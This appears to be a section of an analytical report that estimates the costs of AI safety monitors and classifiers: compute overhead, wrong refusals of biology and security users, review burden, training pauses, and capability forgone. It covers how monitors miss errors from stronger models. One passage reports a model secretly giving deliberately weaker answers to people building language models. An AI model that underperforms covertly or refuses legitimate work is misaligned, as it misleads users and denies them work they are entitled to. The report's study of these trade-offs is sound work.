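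A falling *m* can also mean that the monitor is becoming less able to follow the guarded model's work. In *Variation in Verification*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) had 15 models check each other's answers. Qwen2.5-72B recognised 68% of the wrong mathematics answers from Llama-3.1-8B, but only 17% of those from the stronger Qwen3-32B. Weaker models often contradicted themselves or made other obvious slips, while stronger models made mistakes that fitted into a consistent argument. None of the models was trying to deceive the verifier.

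The verifier in that example has more than twice as many parameters as Qwen3-32B, so a size ratio can hide a gap in ability. A larger verifier didn't always help, and GPT-4o's advantage over a 7-billion-parameter verifier shrank as the models they checked became stronger.

A developer may respond to weaker detection by flagging more steps, which can cancel the saving from a lower *m*. With the 400-billion-parameter model, the overhead returns to 38% once the system resamples 14.2% of steps instead of 10%.

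Better training can reduce the compute a monitor needs with little loss of ability. *Shrinking the Generation-Verification Gap with Weak Verifiers* (2025) describes Weaver, a system that combines the scores of more than 30 verifiers. A smaller model trained to imitate Weaver, called a distilled version, kept most of the improvement in accuracy and used 97.3% less compute.

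## Wrong refusals, delay and human review

Compute overhead doesn't include the harmless requests a monitor blocks, the hours people spend checking its flags, or the research delayed while a developer strengthens its safeguards. For Anthropic's classifiers, wrong refusals alone cost more than the compute if each one wastes more than about four to seven minutes of a user's time.

To find that break-even point, let *c* be the cost of running the guarded model for one exchange, *h* the compute overhead, *f* the share of exchanges that the monitor wrongly refuses, and *V* the average loss from a wrong refusal. Refusals cost more than the compute if

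$$fV > hc, \quad \text{or} \quad V > \frac{h}{f}\,c$$

The 2025 Constitutional Classifiers had an overhead of 23.7% and raised refusals by 0.38 percentage points, so *h*/*f* is 62. At list prices, an average exchange with Claude 3.5 Sonnet cost about 6.7 cents, which puts the break-even loss at $4.20. The 2026 system has an overhead of about 1% on Claude Opus 4.0 and a flag rate of 0.05%, so *h*/*f* is 20, but an Opus exchange costs five times as much, which raises the break-even loss to $6.70. At $60 an hour, these losses equal about four and seven minutes of a user's time. The actual loss can be far smaller, if the user rephrases the question and gets an answer in 20 seconds, or far larger, if the user abandons a day's work.

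### What the refusal figures measure

Sharma and colleagues measured the 0.38-point rise on 5,000 conversations from free and paying users of Claude.ai. That is only 19 extra refusals, so the true rise could be anywhere from about 0.2 to 0.6 points. The 0.05% rate in *Constitutional Classifiers++* comes from a month of shadow deployment, in which a monitor scores real traffic without blocking anything. Over 10 million harmless exchanges, a rate of 0.38% would produce 38,000 wrong refusals, compared with 5,000 at 0.05%.

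The two papers give several other refusal figures. In this table, CBRN stands for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons:

| System | What it blocks | Refusals on real traffic |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 prototype | CBRN | About 44% |
| 2025 Haiku classifiers | Chemical weapons | 0.38 points above the unguarded model |
| 2025 improved method, wider rules | CBRN | About 1.74% |
| Old design, rebuilt for the 2026 paper | CBRN | 0.073% |
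| 2026 production system | CBRN | 0.05% |

The 2026 paper compares its 0.05% refusal rate with the earlier 0.38%, which is more than seven times higher. The redesign itself accounts for a much smaller reduction, because the rebuilt version of the old design had a refusal rate of only 0.073%. Most of the difference probably comes from stricter thresholds and differences in training and traffic.

Saving compute may have slightly increased refusals. The earlier two-stage cascade refused only 0.036% of traffic, but its overhead on Opus 4.0 would be about 8%, compared with 1% for the production system. Over 10,000 exchanges, the production system saves the compute of about 700 Opus exchanges and adds 1.4 refusals. At Opus prices, the savings outweigh the added refusals unless each wrong refusal costs more than about $165. This assumes that the difference in refusals comes from the design and not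 from the thresholds.

Refusals are also much more common in some fields than others. On 1,000 harmless chemistry conversations, Claude refused 3.6%, and the 2025 Haiku classifiers blocked another 3.4%, nine times their rate on general traffic. The classifiers flagged 1.5% of the chemistry questions in MMLU, a broad exam-style benchmark, but 26% of those in GPQA, a graduate-level one. Sharma and colleagues found that larger classifiers generally flagged less harmless content at the same detection rate, so a developer can use more compute to reduce wrong refusals. They compared the classifiers at a detection rate of only 20%, so the benefit could be different at the higher rates a live service needs.

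### Reviewing flags when harm is rare

Suppose that 1 exchange in 100,000 is harmful, a tenth of the rate in the report's first example, and that a monitor has a 90% detection rate and a 0.05% false positive rate. Among 10 million exchanges, 100 are harmful, and the monitor flags 90 of them. It also flags about 5,000 of the harmless ones:

$$\frac{90}{90 + 5{,}000} = 1.8\%$$

Less than 2% of the monitor's flags are correct, and the share would still be only 2% if the monitor caught all 100 harmful exchanges. For half its flags to be correct at 90% detection, it would need a false positive rate of 0.0009%, about 1/55 of the original rate.

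If a person spent five minutes on each flag, reviewing all 5,090 would take 424 hours, or nearly five hours for each harmful exchange found. At $60 an hour, the labour would cost about $25,000, even with the low false positive rate of the 2026 system. That is about three-quarters of the cost of the monitor's compute, which comes to about $34,000 for the same traffic at an overhead of 1% on Opus 4.0.

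Another model can do some of the reviewing. Suppose an automated investigator uses as much compute on each flag as ten exchanges do, clears 90% of the false flags and keeps 95% of the true ones. Reviewers then see about 590 flags, 15% of them correct, and their work falls to 49 hours. The investigator adds 0.5% to the compute overhead, or about $17,000, and saves about $22,500 in labour. It also wrongly clears four or five harmful exchanges. The saving would be smaller if the first monitor's mistakes were hard cases that the investigator also misjudged.

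A classifier can block a reply automatically, so people don't have to review every flag. Human judgement matters more before a developer closes an account or pauses an agent's work. Waiting for a second flag before taking either step protects most users but does little for specialists. At the 2025 classifiers' general false-flag rate of 0.38%, about 6% of ordinary users would get two or more false flags in 100 conversations, compared with 86% of users who discussed only chemistry, where the rate is 3.4%.

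Review also requires access to what users wrote. When Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5, it began keeping all traffic to its most capable models for 30 days, partly to find new attacks and reduce false positives. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article in the newsletter The Batch, reports that the ARC Prize Foundation declined to run its private reasoning tests on the model because of this policy. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* announced an alternative in which business customers store the data themselves. By default, the customers also do any human review themselves, instead of Anthropic doing it.

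### What rerouting cost Claude Fable 5's users

Fable 5's safeguards send flagged requests to a weaker model, which at launch was Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports that this happened in less than 5% of sessions on average. A session can contain many exchanges, so the figure isn't directly comparable with the 0.05% flag rate. If sessions averaged 20 exchanges and each affected session had one rerouted request, a 5% session rate would mean that 0.25% of exchanges were rerouted.

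The rate was much higher for some kinds of work. According to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, the testing company Artificial Analysis saw Fable switch to Opus on about 8% of its tasks, mostly science questions. On Agents' Last Exam, a benchmark of long tasks, evaluators reported refusals on about 35% of them. Another tester, Vals AI, found that Fable refused nearly all biology and cybersecurity questions.

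Vals AI's results show how an average can hide these losses. Fable scored 75.14% on the company's overall index when Opus answered the refused questions, and 74.92% when refusals counted as failures. But on GPQA Diamond, a set of hard science questions, the same change lowered Fable's score from 93.18% to 55.56% and its rank from second to 94th.

What a user loses depends on how they reach the model. In Anthropic's apps, the weaker model answers and the user sees a notice. Developers who connect their own software get a refusal by default, unless they set up a fallback. With the fallback, a biologist loses the difference in ability between the two models. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) allows an estimate of this, because it tests Claude Mythos 5, which is the same underlying model as Fable without some of the safeguards:

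| Task | Mythos 5 | Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Biology questions about patents | 79.8% | 68.8% |
| Inferring a molecule's function from its structure | 87.2% | 79.0% |
| Finding errors in laboratory protocols | 66.7% | 59.6% |
| Organic chemistry | 90.1% | 86.2% |
| Single-cell data analysis | 59.3% | 58.2% |

Security users lost more performance to the classifiers. Mythos 5 substantially outperformed Opus 4.8 on every cybersecurity test in the document, but Fable, with its classifiers, scored roughly the same as Opus. Anthropic warns on its support page that fallback rates will be high in cybersecurity, though Fable can help with routine tasks.

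Anthropic has since narrowed the restrictions. Its August update, which cut biology-related switches by about 85%, mainly helped students, clinicians and people with everyday health questions. Requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design still went to Opus 5, and Anthropic acknowledged that Fable wasn't yet usable for professional biology research or drug development. In September, Fable 5.1 reduced cybersecurity interventions in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, by about 60% per session, partly because it let users search source code for vulnerabilities. Requests for penetration testing (attacking a system with its owner's permission to find weaknesses) still go to a weaker model. According to the Fable 5.1 system card, Anthropic chose a wider safety margin because the new model was better at hacking, so the classifiers still block some harmless work.

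These interventions can also drive customers away from a developer. Joseph Perla, who founded a company that routes requests among AI models, told Axios that users wanted to rely less on Claude partly because of the interventions (*Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards*, 2026).

Fable at first gave deliberately weaker answers to people building large language models, without telling them. Fortune (2026) reported Anthropic's estimate that this restriction would affect about 0.03% of traffic. Anthropic expected most of that traffic to come from fewer than 0.1% of organisations, according to the original system card, quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*. If those organisations had ordinary amounts of traffic, the restriction would have affected about 30% or more of their requests. After criticism, Anthropic replaced it with a visible switch to Opus.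 When users see the switch, they can at least try another tool instead of unknowingly trusting a poor answer.

### The delays at OpenAI in August 2026

OpenAI's 20% monitoring overhead doesn't include the time it lost while strengthening its safeguards. In its August 2026 post, OpenAI described several stoppages that followed the Hugging Face breach and the company's early findings about Astra:

| Work that stopped | What had to happen first |
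|---|---|
| Model use in research clusters where runs could execute code or reach the internet | Safer code execution and a check of each workload |
| Two weeks of reinforcement learning on models intended for release | Stronger research environments and wider monitoring |
| The largest planned reinforcement learning run | Tests of the safeguards and more evidence that the model was aligned |
| Many workloads involving Astra | A move to more isolated environments |

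OpenAI mentions wider monitoring only as part of the two-week pause and doesn't say how much of that time it took. The company's phrase "great cost and delays to frontier research" refers to the work of securing its research environments, which included isolating untrusted code, restricting network access and removing shared services that an attacker could exploit. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that the paused Astra workloads were waiting to meet the tougher security standard. Monitoring therefore doesn't account for all the delays.

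Monitoring can also cause delays. When OpenAI's system raises a highest-priority alert, staff have 30 minutes to establish that it is a false positive. If they can't, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity, so a harmless but ambiguous case can stop a run. Real problems take longer to fix. In July 2026, OpenAI reported that monitored internal use of a long-running model had revealed unwanted behaviour that earlier tests had missed. The company suspended access until it had written new tests and improved the model and its safeguards.

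A pause can waste more accelerator time than monitoring uses if the chips stand idle. By the earlier estimates, monitoring adds between 5% and 13% to a training run. Two idle weeks equal the time monitoring would add to a run of about 15 weeks at 13%, or about 40 weeks at 5%. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that smaller training runs and other research continued, so OpenAI probably didn't leave all the chips idle. The main loss may have been two weeks of progress on the affected models, which developers can't recover by using the chips for other work.

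Investigating an incident also takes compute. Experts who spoke to Fortune in early August estimated that OpenAI had spent between $4 million and $15 million on compute to investigate the Hugging Face attack. Neither the monitoring overhead nor the length of the pause includes that expense.

### Whether compute can price a refusal

The simplest way to estimate the compute added by wrong refusals is to count retries. If users retry 5,000 wrongly refused exchanges out of 10 million, and every retry succeeds, compute use rises by 0.05%. This estimate works for users who can rephrase their question, but not for those whose whole field the monitor blocks.

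Suppose 100,000 people each have 100 exchanges with a model, and the monitor refuses 5,000 of the 10 million. If it spreads the refusals evenly, about one user in twenty loses a single exchange. If it instead refuses everything that 50 virologists ask, those 50 people lose the model entirely and nobody else is refused. The refusal rate, the compute overhead and the compute needed to retry are the same in both cases. Spending more compute on retries wouldn't help the virologists, because the same classifier would refuse those attempts too.

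Some researchers had a similar experience with Fable 5. The Executive Brief's *Claude Fable 5 blocks "Hello" in under 5% of sessions, Anthropic admits* mentions a disease-modelling scientist among users who reported a switch on their first message. A published false positive rate may not count such cases as mistakes. If a developer's rules require a classifier to block virology, blocking a legitimate virologist is correct under those rules. Retraining the classifier to follow the same rules more accurately wouldn't restore the virologist's access.

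When a weaker model answers instead, part of the loss can be measured in compute. A developer could estimate how much training compute separates the two models' abilities in the blocked field, then count that loss only for the affected users. When the system refuses outright, there is no second score to compare. The loss then depends on what else the researcher can use, and ranges from a few minutes, if an equally good model is available elsewhere, to possibly the whole project, if none is.

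How much the safeguards hurt users also depends on what would have happened without them. Mowshowitz argues in the LessWrong version of *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* that the practical alternative to using Opus in 5% of cases was using it in all of them, because Anthropic wouldn't have released Fable unguarded. Anthropic estimates that waiting for more precise biology safeguards would have delayed the general release by weeks or months. Compared with those alternatives, a biologist who gets Opus is no worse off than before, and other users get a better model sooner. But the biologist is still at a disadvantage to any competitor with access to the unrestricted model.

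Anthropic's remedy is to vet professionals and give them Mythos 5.1, the version of Fable 5.1 with looser safeguards for their field. As of September 2026, it had enrolled its first life scientists, and only certain US organisations could use the model. Other biologists couldn't get the missing capability by paying more per token.

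## Restating runtime overhead as capability forgone

Compute that runs a monitor can't also run the guarded model, so a developer can restate an overhead as the performance the model would have gained from that compute. On mid-range assumptions, a 20% overhead lowers an agent's score by about 0.8 points on a 100-point benchmark. Recovering those points would take about 20% more training compute, or two to seven weeks of progress at AI developers' current pace. A 1% overhead lowers the score by a few hundredths of a point, which would take less than three days to recover.

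### What a fixed inference budget leaves

Suppose a developer has 1,000 accelerators to split between an agent and its monitor. With an overhead of *h*, the monitor uses *h* units of compute for each unit the agent uses, so the agent gets 1/(1 + *h*) of the total. At 20% overhead, the agent gets about 833 accelerators and the monitor gets about 167.

A developer can make up for the runtime overhead by serving fewer users, which doesn't affect the quality of each answer. To keep serving everyone, it has to shorten the model's reasoning, draw fewer samples or switch to a smaller model, which makes the answers worse.

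On many tasks, scores rise roughly in line with the logarithm of inference compute, so that each tenfold increase adds about the same number of points. If that number is *b*, then

$$\text{points lost} = b\,\log_{10}(1+h)$$

The table takes *b* = 10 and the three overheads that the report has discussed most, from Anthropic's 2025 classifiers, OpenAI's agent monitoring and Anthropic's 2026 system:

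| Overhead | Share of the budget left for the guarded model | Points lost if *b* = 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 23.7% | 80.8% | 0.92 |
| 20% | 83.3% | 0.79 |
| 1% | 99.0% | 0.04 |

The losses are small because a 1.2-fold change in compute is only 8% of a tenfold change on a logarithmic scale.

### Measured values of *b*

Two studies that appeared earlier in connection with resampling give enough data to calculate *b*. Montgomery and colleagues (2025) drew 32 answers to each contest mathematics problem instead of one. Lee and colleagues (2026) had a web agent propose five actions at every step. Dividing the change in score by the logarithm of the change in compute gives these values:

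| Test | Increase in inference compute | Score before and after | *b* | Points lost at 20% overhead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, most common answer | 32-fold | 51.9 to 66.6 | 9.8 | 0.8 |
| Mathematics, answer chosen by a scoring model | 32-fold | 51.9 to 60.8 | 5.9 | 0.5 |
| Web tasks, most common action | 4.8-fold | 38.8 to 42.4 | 5.3 | 0.4 |
| Web tasks, with an arbiter when proposals disagree | about 4.5-fold | 38.8 to 47.9 | about 14 | 1.1 |
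| Longer web tasks, most common action | about 5-fold | 22.6 to 20.2 | −3.4 | none |

The assumed value of 10 is reasonable for these tests, but the results vary widely and depend as much on how the agent uses the extra compute as on the task. On the first set of web tasks, the arbiter more than doubled the same agent's gain from extra compute. On the longer tasks, extra votes made results worse, so a developer using that method would have lost no capability by giving the compute to a monitor.

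All five values come from drawing more samples rather than from letting a current frontier model reason for longer. Developers now use most extra inference compute for longer reasoning, where *b* could be higher. *b* may also differ between models. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) describes METR's hypothesis that some models use extra output tokens better than others. METR offered it in a research note that had less review than its usual reports. If the hypothesis is right, a model that uses long reasoning well loses more points to the same overhead.

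A developer could hardly measure such a loss directly. For an agent that solves half its tasks, distinguishing 50% from 49.2% would take about 31,000 independent tasks at each of the full and reduced compute budgets. It is therefore easier to calculate the capability lost to a small overhead from a curve of capability against compute that covers a much larger range.

### The exchange rate between inference and training

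A model with more training can reach the same score with less inference. If a tenfold change in inference compute is worth a 10^*x*-fold change in training compute, the training-compute equivalent of an overhead is

$$F = (1+h)^x$$

With *x* = 1, a developer that loses a sixth of its inference compute to a 20% overhead needs 1.2 times as much training compute to recover the lost performance. If the score on a given task rises by *a* points per tenfold increase in training compute and *b* points per tenfold increase in inference compute, the exchange rate for that task is *x* = *b*/*a*.

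*Trading off compute in training and inference* (Villalobos and Atkinson, 2023) is the main source for *x*. It estimates that, on most language tasks, using 10 to 100 times as much inference compute reduces the training compute needed by about a factor of ten, which puts *x* between 0.5 and 1. It also finds that cutting inference compute tenfold without losing performance takes 10 to 100 times as much training compute, which puts *x* between 1 and 2. The second range is more relevant here because monitoring takes inference compute away.

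Their results for individual techniques spread over both ranges. The compute columns are in powers of ten:

| Technique | Inference compute | Training compute it trades for | *x* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training a smaller model on more text | 0.7 | 1.2 | 1.7 |
| Search in the board game Hex, near perfect play | 1.1 | 1.6 | 1.5 |
| Pruning (removing unneeded weights), largest models tested | 1 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
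| Many code solutions, ten submissions allowed | 1.45 | 1 | 0.7 |
| Search in Hex, weaker play | 1.6 | 1 | 0.6 |
| Many code solutions, every one checked | 6 | 3 | 0.5 |

The last row is based on a curve that Villalobos and Atkinson extended to twice the range of their data, and they have little confidence in it.

### Why the rate depends on how the model was trained

The first row of the table comes from a scaling law, and the same law shows why one model can have a much higher *x* than another. A model with *N* parameters that trains on *D* tokens has a prediction error of

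$$L = E + A N^{-\alpha} + B D^{-\beta}$$

Inference takes 2*N* operations per token and training takes 6*ND* in all. Reducing *N* slightly and raising *D* just enough to keep *L* constant gives

$$x = \frac{\alpha A N^{-\alpha}}{\beta B D^{-\beta}} - 1$$

If the developer chose the model's size to get the lowest error from its training compute, the two parts of the fraction are equal and *x* is zero. A slightly smaller model trained on slightly more text performs equally well for the same training compute, so the developer can offset a small runtime overhead without using more of it.

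Few developers of popular models are in that position. Most deliberately train smaller models on more text, because inference for millions of users can take more compute than training. With the exponents that Hoffmann and colleagues published for this law in 2022 (0.34 for parameters and 0.28 for text), a model trained on ten times the optimal amount of text per parameter has an *x* of about 1. Further overtraining raises *x*, since the developer has already made the easiest cuts to inference compute.

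For models that write thousands of tokens of reasoning, however, *x* could be well below 1. These models already use a lot of inference compute, so a developer may be able to shorten the reasoning with little loss. The ranges from Villalobos and Atkinson are averages over changes of tenfold or more, while an overhead of 20% is a much smaller change. Villalobos and Atkinson count an exchange as efficient if it is better than six to one, so even within the efficient range, the rate for a small change could be anywhere from 1/6 to 6.

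### Compute-equivalent gain

Another way to estimate *x* starts from techniques that improve a finished model. Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, compare such techniques by their compute-equivalent gain, the factor by which training compute would have to rise to give the same improvement. The calculation has four steps:

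1. Measure the performance of a model trained with compute *C*.
2. Measure its performance with the technique added.
3. Estimate the training compute *C′* that would give the second result without the technique.
4. Divide *C′* by *C*.

For a monitor, the developer runs the calculation in reverse. The developer measures performance with the full inference budget and again with 1/(1 + *h*) of it, then estimates how much extra training would close the gap.

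Some of the techniques that Davidson and colleagues surveyed use much more inference compute, and those give a value for *x*, the logarithm of the gain divided by the logarithm of the extra inference. Most of the gains are lower limits, so the values are too:

| Technique | Compute-equivalent gain | Inference compute | *x* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning step by step | Over 9 | 10 times | Over 0.95 |
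| A verifier chooses from 100 solutions | Over 26 | 200 times | Over 0.6 |
| An agent that searches over and reflects on its attempts | Over 10 | About 80 times | Over 0.5 |

These values may include gains that came from a better method rather than from inference compute. In the same survey, a verifier that received feedback on each step of a solution had a gain of about 8 over one trained only on final answers, with no extra inference. Davidson and colleagues also warn that a gain of 5 on one benchmark doesn't make a technique as useful overall as five times the training, because more training improves a model on nearly everything.

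### Newer estimates of the rate

In the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds*, models in one band of training compute need about 111,300 inference tokens to score 70% on GPQA Diamond, the set of hard science questions mentioned earlier. Models with a tenth as much training compute need 1.6 million. The article describes this gap as 1.4 powers of ten, which would make *x* about 0.7. But 1.6 million is only 14.4 times 111,300, or 1.16 powers of ten, which makes *x* about 0.86. Both values apply to adding inference to a model with less training, and both fall within the 2023 range of 0.5 to 1.

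Several later works assume that *x* is 1. *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth* (2025) treats doubling training compute as making up for halving inference compute, but it takes this from Villalobos and Atkinson, so it isn't independent evidence. Epoch AI's *Train once, deploy many* uses the same rate in an example where training and inference each take 10²⁶ operations and doubling either one doubles the output. Epoch AI warns that training and inference compute can be traded this way only within a limited range, often a few powers of ten. That range is far wider than any overhead in this report requires.

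In that example, the developer can offset a 20% overhead by raising total compute by about 10%. One way is to raise training compute by 20%, which adds 10% to the total because training is half of it. Another is to raise training and inference compute by 9.5% each, since 1.095 × 1.095 is about 1.2.

The next table gives the extra training compute that would offset each overhead:

| Overhead | *x* = 0.5 | *x* = 1 | *x* = 2 |
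|---|---|---|---|
| 23.7% | 11% | 24% | 53% |
| 20% | 10% | 20% | 44% |
| 1% | 0.5% | 1% | 2% |

### From training compute to days

Effective compute is training compute adjusted for better algorithms. If a new training method needs half as many operations to reach the same result, it counts as a doubling. If effective compute grows by a factor *g* each year, the time it takes to grow by the training-compute equivalent is

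$$t = 365 \times \frac{x \ln(1+h)}{\ln g} \ \text{days}$$

With *g* = 4 and *x* = 1, a model with a 20% monitoring overhead performs like an unmonitored one from 48 days earlier. With a 1% overhead, the lag is 2.6 days. The lag stays the same from year to year if the overhead does, but it would grow if monitoring also slowed the research that produces better models.

Fourfold growth is a low estimate because it covers only physical compute, and better algorithms multiply what that compute can achieve. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* puts the growth in compute spending at fourfold a year for Anthropic and threefold for OpenAI as of November 2026. Epoch AI's *Training compute of frontier AI models* found that the compute used to train the leading models grew 5.3-fold a year from 2010 to May 2024. For algorithms, Redwood Research's *What's going on with AI progress and trends?* (2025) cites an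 Epoch AI estimate that the compute needed to reach a given prediction error fell about threefold a year. The Alignment Forum version of the essay gives its own guess of closer to 4.5-fold once gains from later training and better software are included.

| Yearly growth in effective compute | What it assumes | 1% overhead | 20% overhead | 23.7% overhead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4-fold | Physical compute only | 2.6 days | 48 days | 56 days |
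| 12-fold | 4-fold compute, 3-fold algorithms | 1.5 days | 27 days | 31 days |
| 24-fold | 5.3-fold compute, 4.5-fold algorithms | 1.1 days | 21 days | 24 days |

Much higher growth rates measure catch-up progress. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* estimates the rate of decline in the training compute needed to match an existing level of capability. A developer that follows others can copy what has already worked, so this rate is weak evidence of how fast the leaders advance.

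A developer can also wait for more chips, in which case *x* doesn't matter. Epoch AI calculates that the world's capacity to run agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while its capacity for 8-bit arithmetic grew 2.6-fold. Capacity grows by 20% in 44 days at the first rate and in 70 days at the second, though new users may take up the increase first.

The lost capability can also be compared with differences between people. Redwood Research's *What does 10x-ing effective compute get you?* roughly estimates, based partly on the exam results of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, that ten times the effective compute raises a model's performance by one human standard deviation. A 20% overhead at *x* = 1 would then lower performance by 0.08 standard deviations, enough to move an exam candidate from the 50th percentile to about the 47th.

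### The acceleration in pretraining loss

The time conversion depends on how fast models are improving now, and in November 2026 new data suggested that the pace had changed. OpenAI published the log-perplexity of 13 of its models, measured before the training that turns a text predictor into an assistant. Log-perplexity measures how badly a model predicts the next token, so lower is better. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, a METR analysis (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026), fitted two straight lines to the data. Log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, 7.1 times as fast.

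If fourfold growth matched the earlier trend, 48 days of progress lowered log-perplexity by about 0.003. The same reduction takes about seven days on the new trend. On this reading, the delay from a 20% overhead has fallen from 48 days to about seven, although the monitor has not changed.

A week is probably too short, because log-perplexity misses much of what makes models better. In OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, chief scientist Jakub Pachocki notes that step-by-step reasoning greatly increases a model's capability without lowering its perplexity. Zvi Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* points out that log-perplexity changed little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart. Models improved enormously in that time through reasoning and later training. The old slope therefore understates how fast models were improving, so the factor of seven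 overstates the acceleration.

In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov tried to separate progress due to pretraining from other progress in open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Among models with the same base perplexity, capability still rose 52% as fast as it did at the open-weight frontier (95% confidence interval 35% to 75%). If the remaining 48% of progress comes from pretraining and only that part sped up sevenfold, models now improve about 3.9 times as fast as before, and progress that took 48 days now takes about 12. Ivanov isn't sure that the result applies to closed models such as OpenAI's.

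The steep part of the curve may also be temporary. *gw's Shortform* (2026), on LessWrong, argues that OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then fixed the problem and applied two years of accumulated research and compute at once. Pachocki similarly attributes the acceleration mostly to long-term research and investment in compute, and less to automation. If gw is right, a developer converting an overhead that will last for years into capability forgone should average over the slow and fast periods. Mowshowitz reports the researcher Toby Ord's concern that the shape of the curve is a measurement artefact, but doubts that it is.

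However, the same 0.003 difference in log-perplexity may now mean a larger difference in capability than it did in 2023. Text is partly unpredictable, so log-perplexity has a floor above zero, and Pachocki expects each small improvement near that floor to bring a larger gain in capability.

Direct measures of capability suggest a smaller acceleration. METR also studied Anthropic's internal data and concluded that capabilities are advancing about twice as fast (range 1.3 to 3) as they did from March 2024 to October 2025, as quoted in Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said that many of METR's conclusions matched his own, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026).

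| Evidence on the 2026 acceleration | Speed-up | What 48 days becomes |
|---|---|---|
| METR's study of Anthropic's capabilities | 2 (1.3 to 3) | 24 days (16 to 37) |
| Pretraining loss, weighted by Ivanov's estimate | 3.9 | 12 days |
| Pretraining loss alone | 7.1 | 7 days |

The first row is the best guide here because it measures what models can do, but the pace varies by test. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* found no acceleration on WeirdML V2, which allows a model only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools. The older, longer delays still apply to work of that kind.

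### One case through all three conversions

In this example, a coding agent solves 50% of the tasks on a benchmark, and its monitor adds 20% overhead. The central estimates are *b* = 10, *x* = 1 and *g* = 12.

The agent keeps 83.3% of its budget, and its score falls to 49.2%. To offset that drop, the developer would need 1.2 times as much training compute, which it gains in 27 days.

Each input is uncertain. OpenAI's 20% is an estimate that varies between workloads, and the illustrative budget for agent monitoring ran from 12% to 30% when only the probes' flag rate changed, so the range for overhead is 10% to 30%. The range for *b* is 5 to 15, which covers the positive results above, and the range for *x* is 0.5 to 2, which covers both directions of the exchange. Effective compute grows between 4-fold and 144-fold a year. The upper end assumes that progress was 12-fold a year and has since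 doubled in speed, which squares the growth factor because capability rises with the logarithm of effective compute.

| Quantity | Low | Central | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of the budget left | 91% | 83% | 77% |
| Points lost | 0.2 | 0.8 | 1.7 |
| Extra training compute to offset the loss | 5% | 20% | 69% |
| Delay | 3.5 days | 27 days | 138 days |

Each low or high figure uses inputs that are all at the favourable or all at the unfavourable end of their ranges, so the true value is unlikely to be near either extreme. Even so, the high figure for the delay is 40 times the low one, compared with 8 times for the score. Every conversion adds another uncertain input, so a developer that has measured *b* for its own task should prefer the first result to the others.

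Changing one input at a time shows where the uncertainty in the delay comes from:

| Input | Range | Delay |
|---|---|---|
| Exchange rate, *x* | 0.5 to 2 | 13 to 54 days |
| Growth in effective compute, *g* | 144-fold to 4-fold | 13 to 48 days |
| Overhead, *h* | 10% to 30% | 14 to 39 days |

A better measurement of *x* would help the most. A developer could make one by running two sizes of model from the same family at several reasoning lengths. At a 1% overhead, none of this matters much, because the delay is between about nine hours and five days over the same ranges of *x* and *g*.

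For comparison, Infobae's *Anthropic plantea tres mediciones para saber qué tan rápido avanza la IA* (2026) reports that in one week of July 2026, Anthropic used 6% of its AI research and development compute for safety work, such as alignment, interpretability and evaluation. If all of that compute would otherwise have gone into training, the safety work delayed Anthropic's progress by about nine days at 12-fold growth.

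### Where the conversions can fail

All three conversions assume that compute limits the guarded model's performance. This is probably true for most leading developers, since demand for AI chips still exceeds supply. But monitoring that runs on idle arithmetic units doesn't reduce the compute available to the guarded model. A developer with cash and access to chips could also buy 20% more capacity and lose money instead of performance. And if the developer would otherwise have used the compute to serve more users or lower its prices, monitoring reduces its sales or revenue but not the model's capability.

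The score conversion also assumes a smooth curve, which individual tasks rarely have. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes a test in which METR gave six AI models up to $10,000 each to speed up the training of a small language model. GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 achieved speed-ups of about 1% and 1.5%. GPT-5 and Opus 4.1 achieved no speed-up that held up when checked, so spending a sixth of their budget on a monitor would not have worsened their results. By METR's rough estimate, human experts need about $2,500 for each 1% speed-up, so losing a sixth of a $10,000 budget, or $1,667, would have reduced their speed-up by about two-thirds of a percentage point.

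Curves can also flatten. Villalobos and Atkinson found that accuracy on code and mathematics stops improving after a certain number of samples if the model can submit only a few of them. A developer on the flat part can give up 20% of its compute without losing accuracy. One just above a threshold could lose far more than the formula predicts, for example if the smaller budget ends a long task shortly before the agent would have finished. Averaging over thousands of varied tasks smooths out most of these irregularities, so the conversion is much more reliable for a general-purpose service than for a single hard project.

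The exchange rate is probably the weakest premise. Villalobos and Atkinson limit their main estimate to tasks that don't depend on specific facts or narrow skills. A model that never learned a fact usually can't recover it by thinking longer, so on such questions extra inference adds little and an overhead sacrifices almost no capability. Two theoretical papers find that the rate varies with task difficulty and the amount of training. In the model analysed by *Demystifying LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025), drawing and scoring more answers beats more training when the scoring model is good and the task is easy, but the advantage shrinks as the task gets harder. In *Learning Shrinks the Hard Tail* (2026), extra attempts help a model more when it has had more training, until the improvement levels off. Davidson and colleagues similarly note that, in practice, step-by-step reasoning usually helps larger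 models more. An *x* measured on last year's model could therefore be too low for this year's.

None of the conversions includes the cost of wrong refusals.

### When the alternative is no deployment

The comparison so far has been with the same model running unmonitored. An unmonitored version may not be available, as with Fable 5's safeguards, and having the model at all then requires accepting the overhead.

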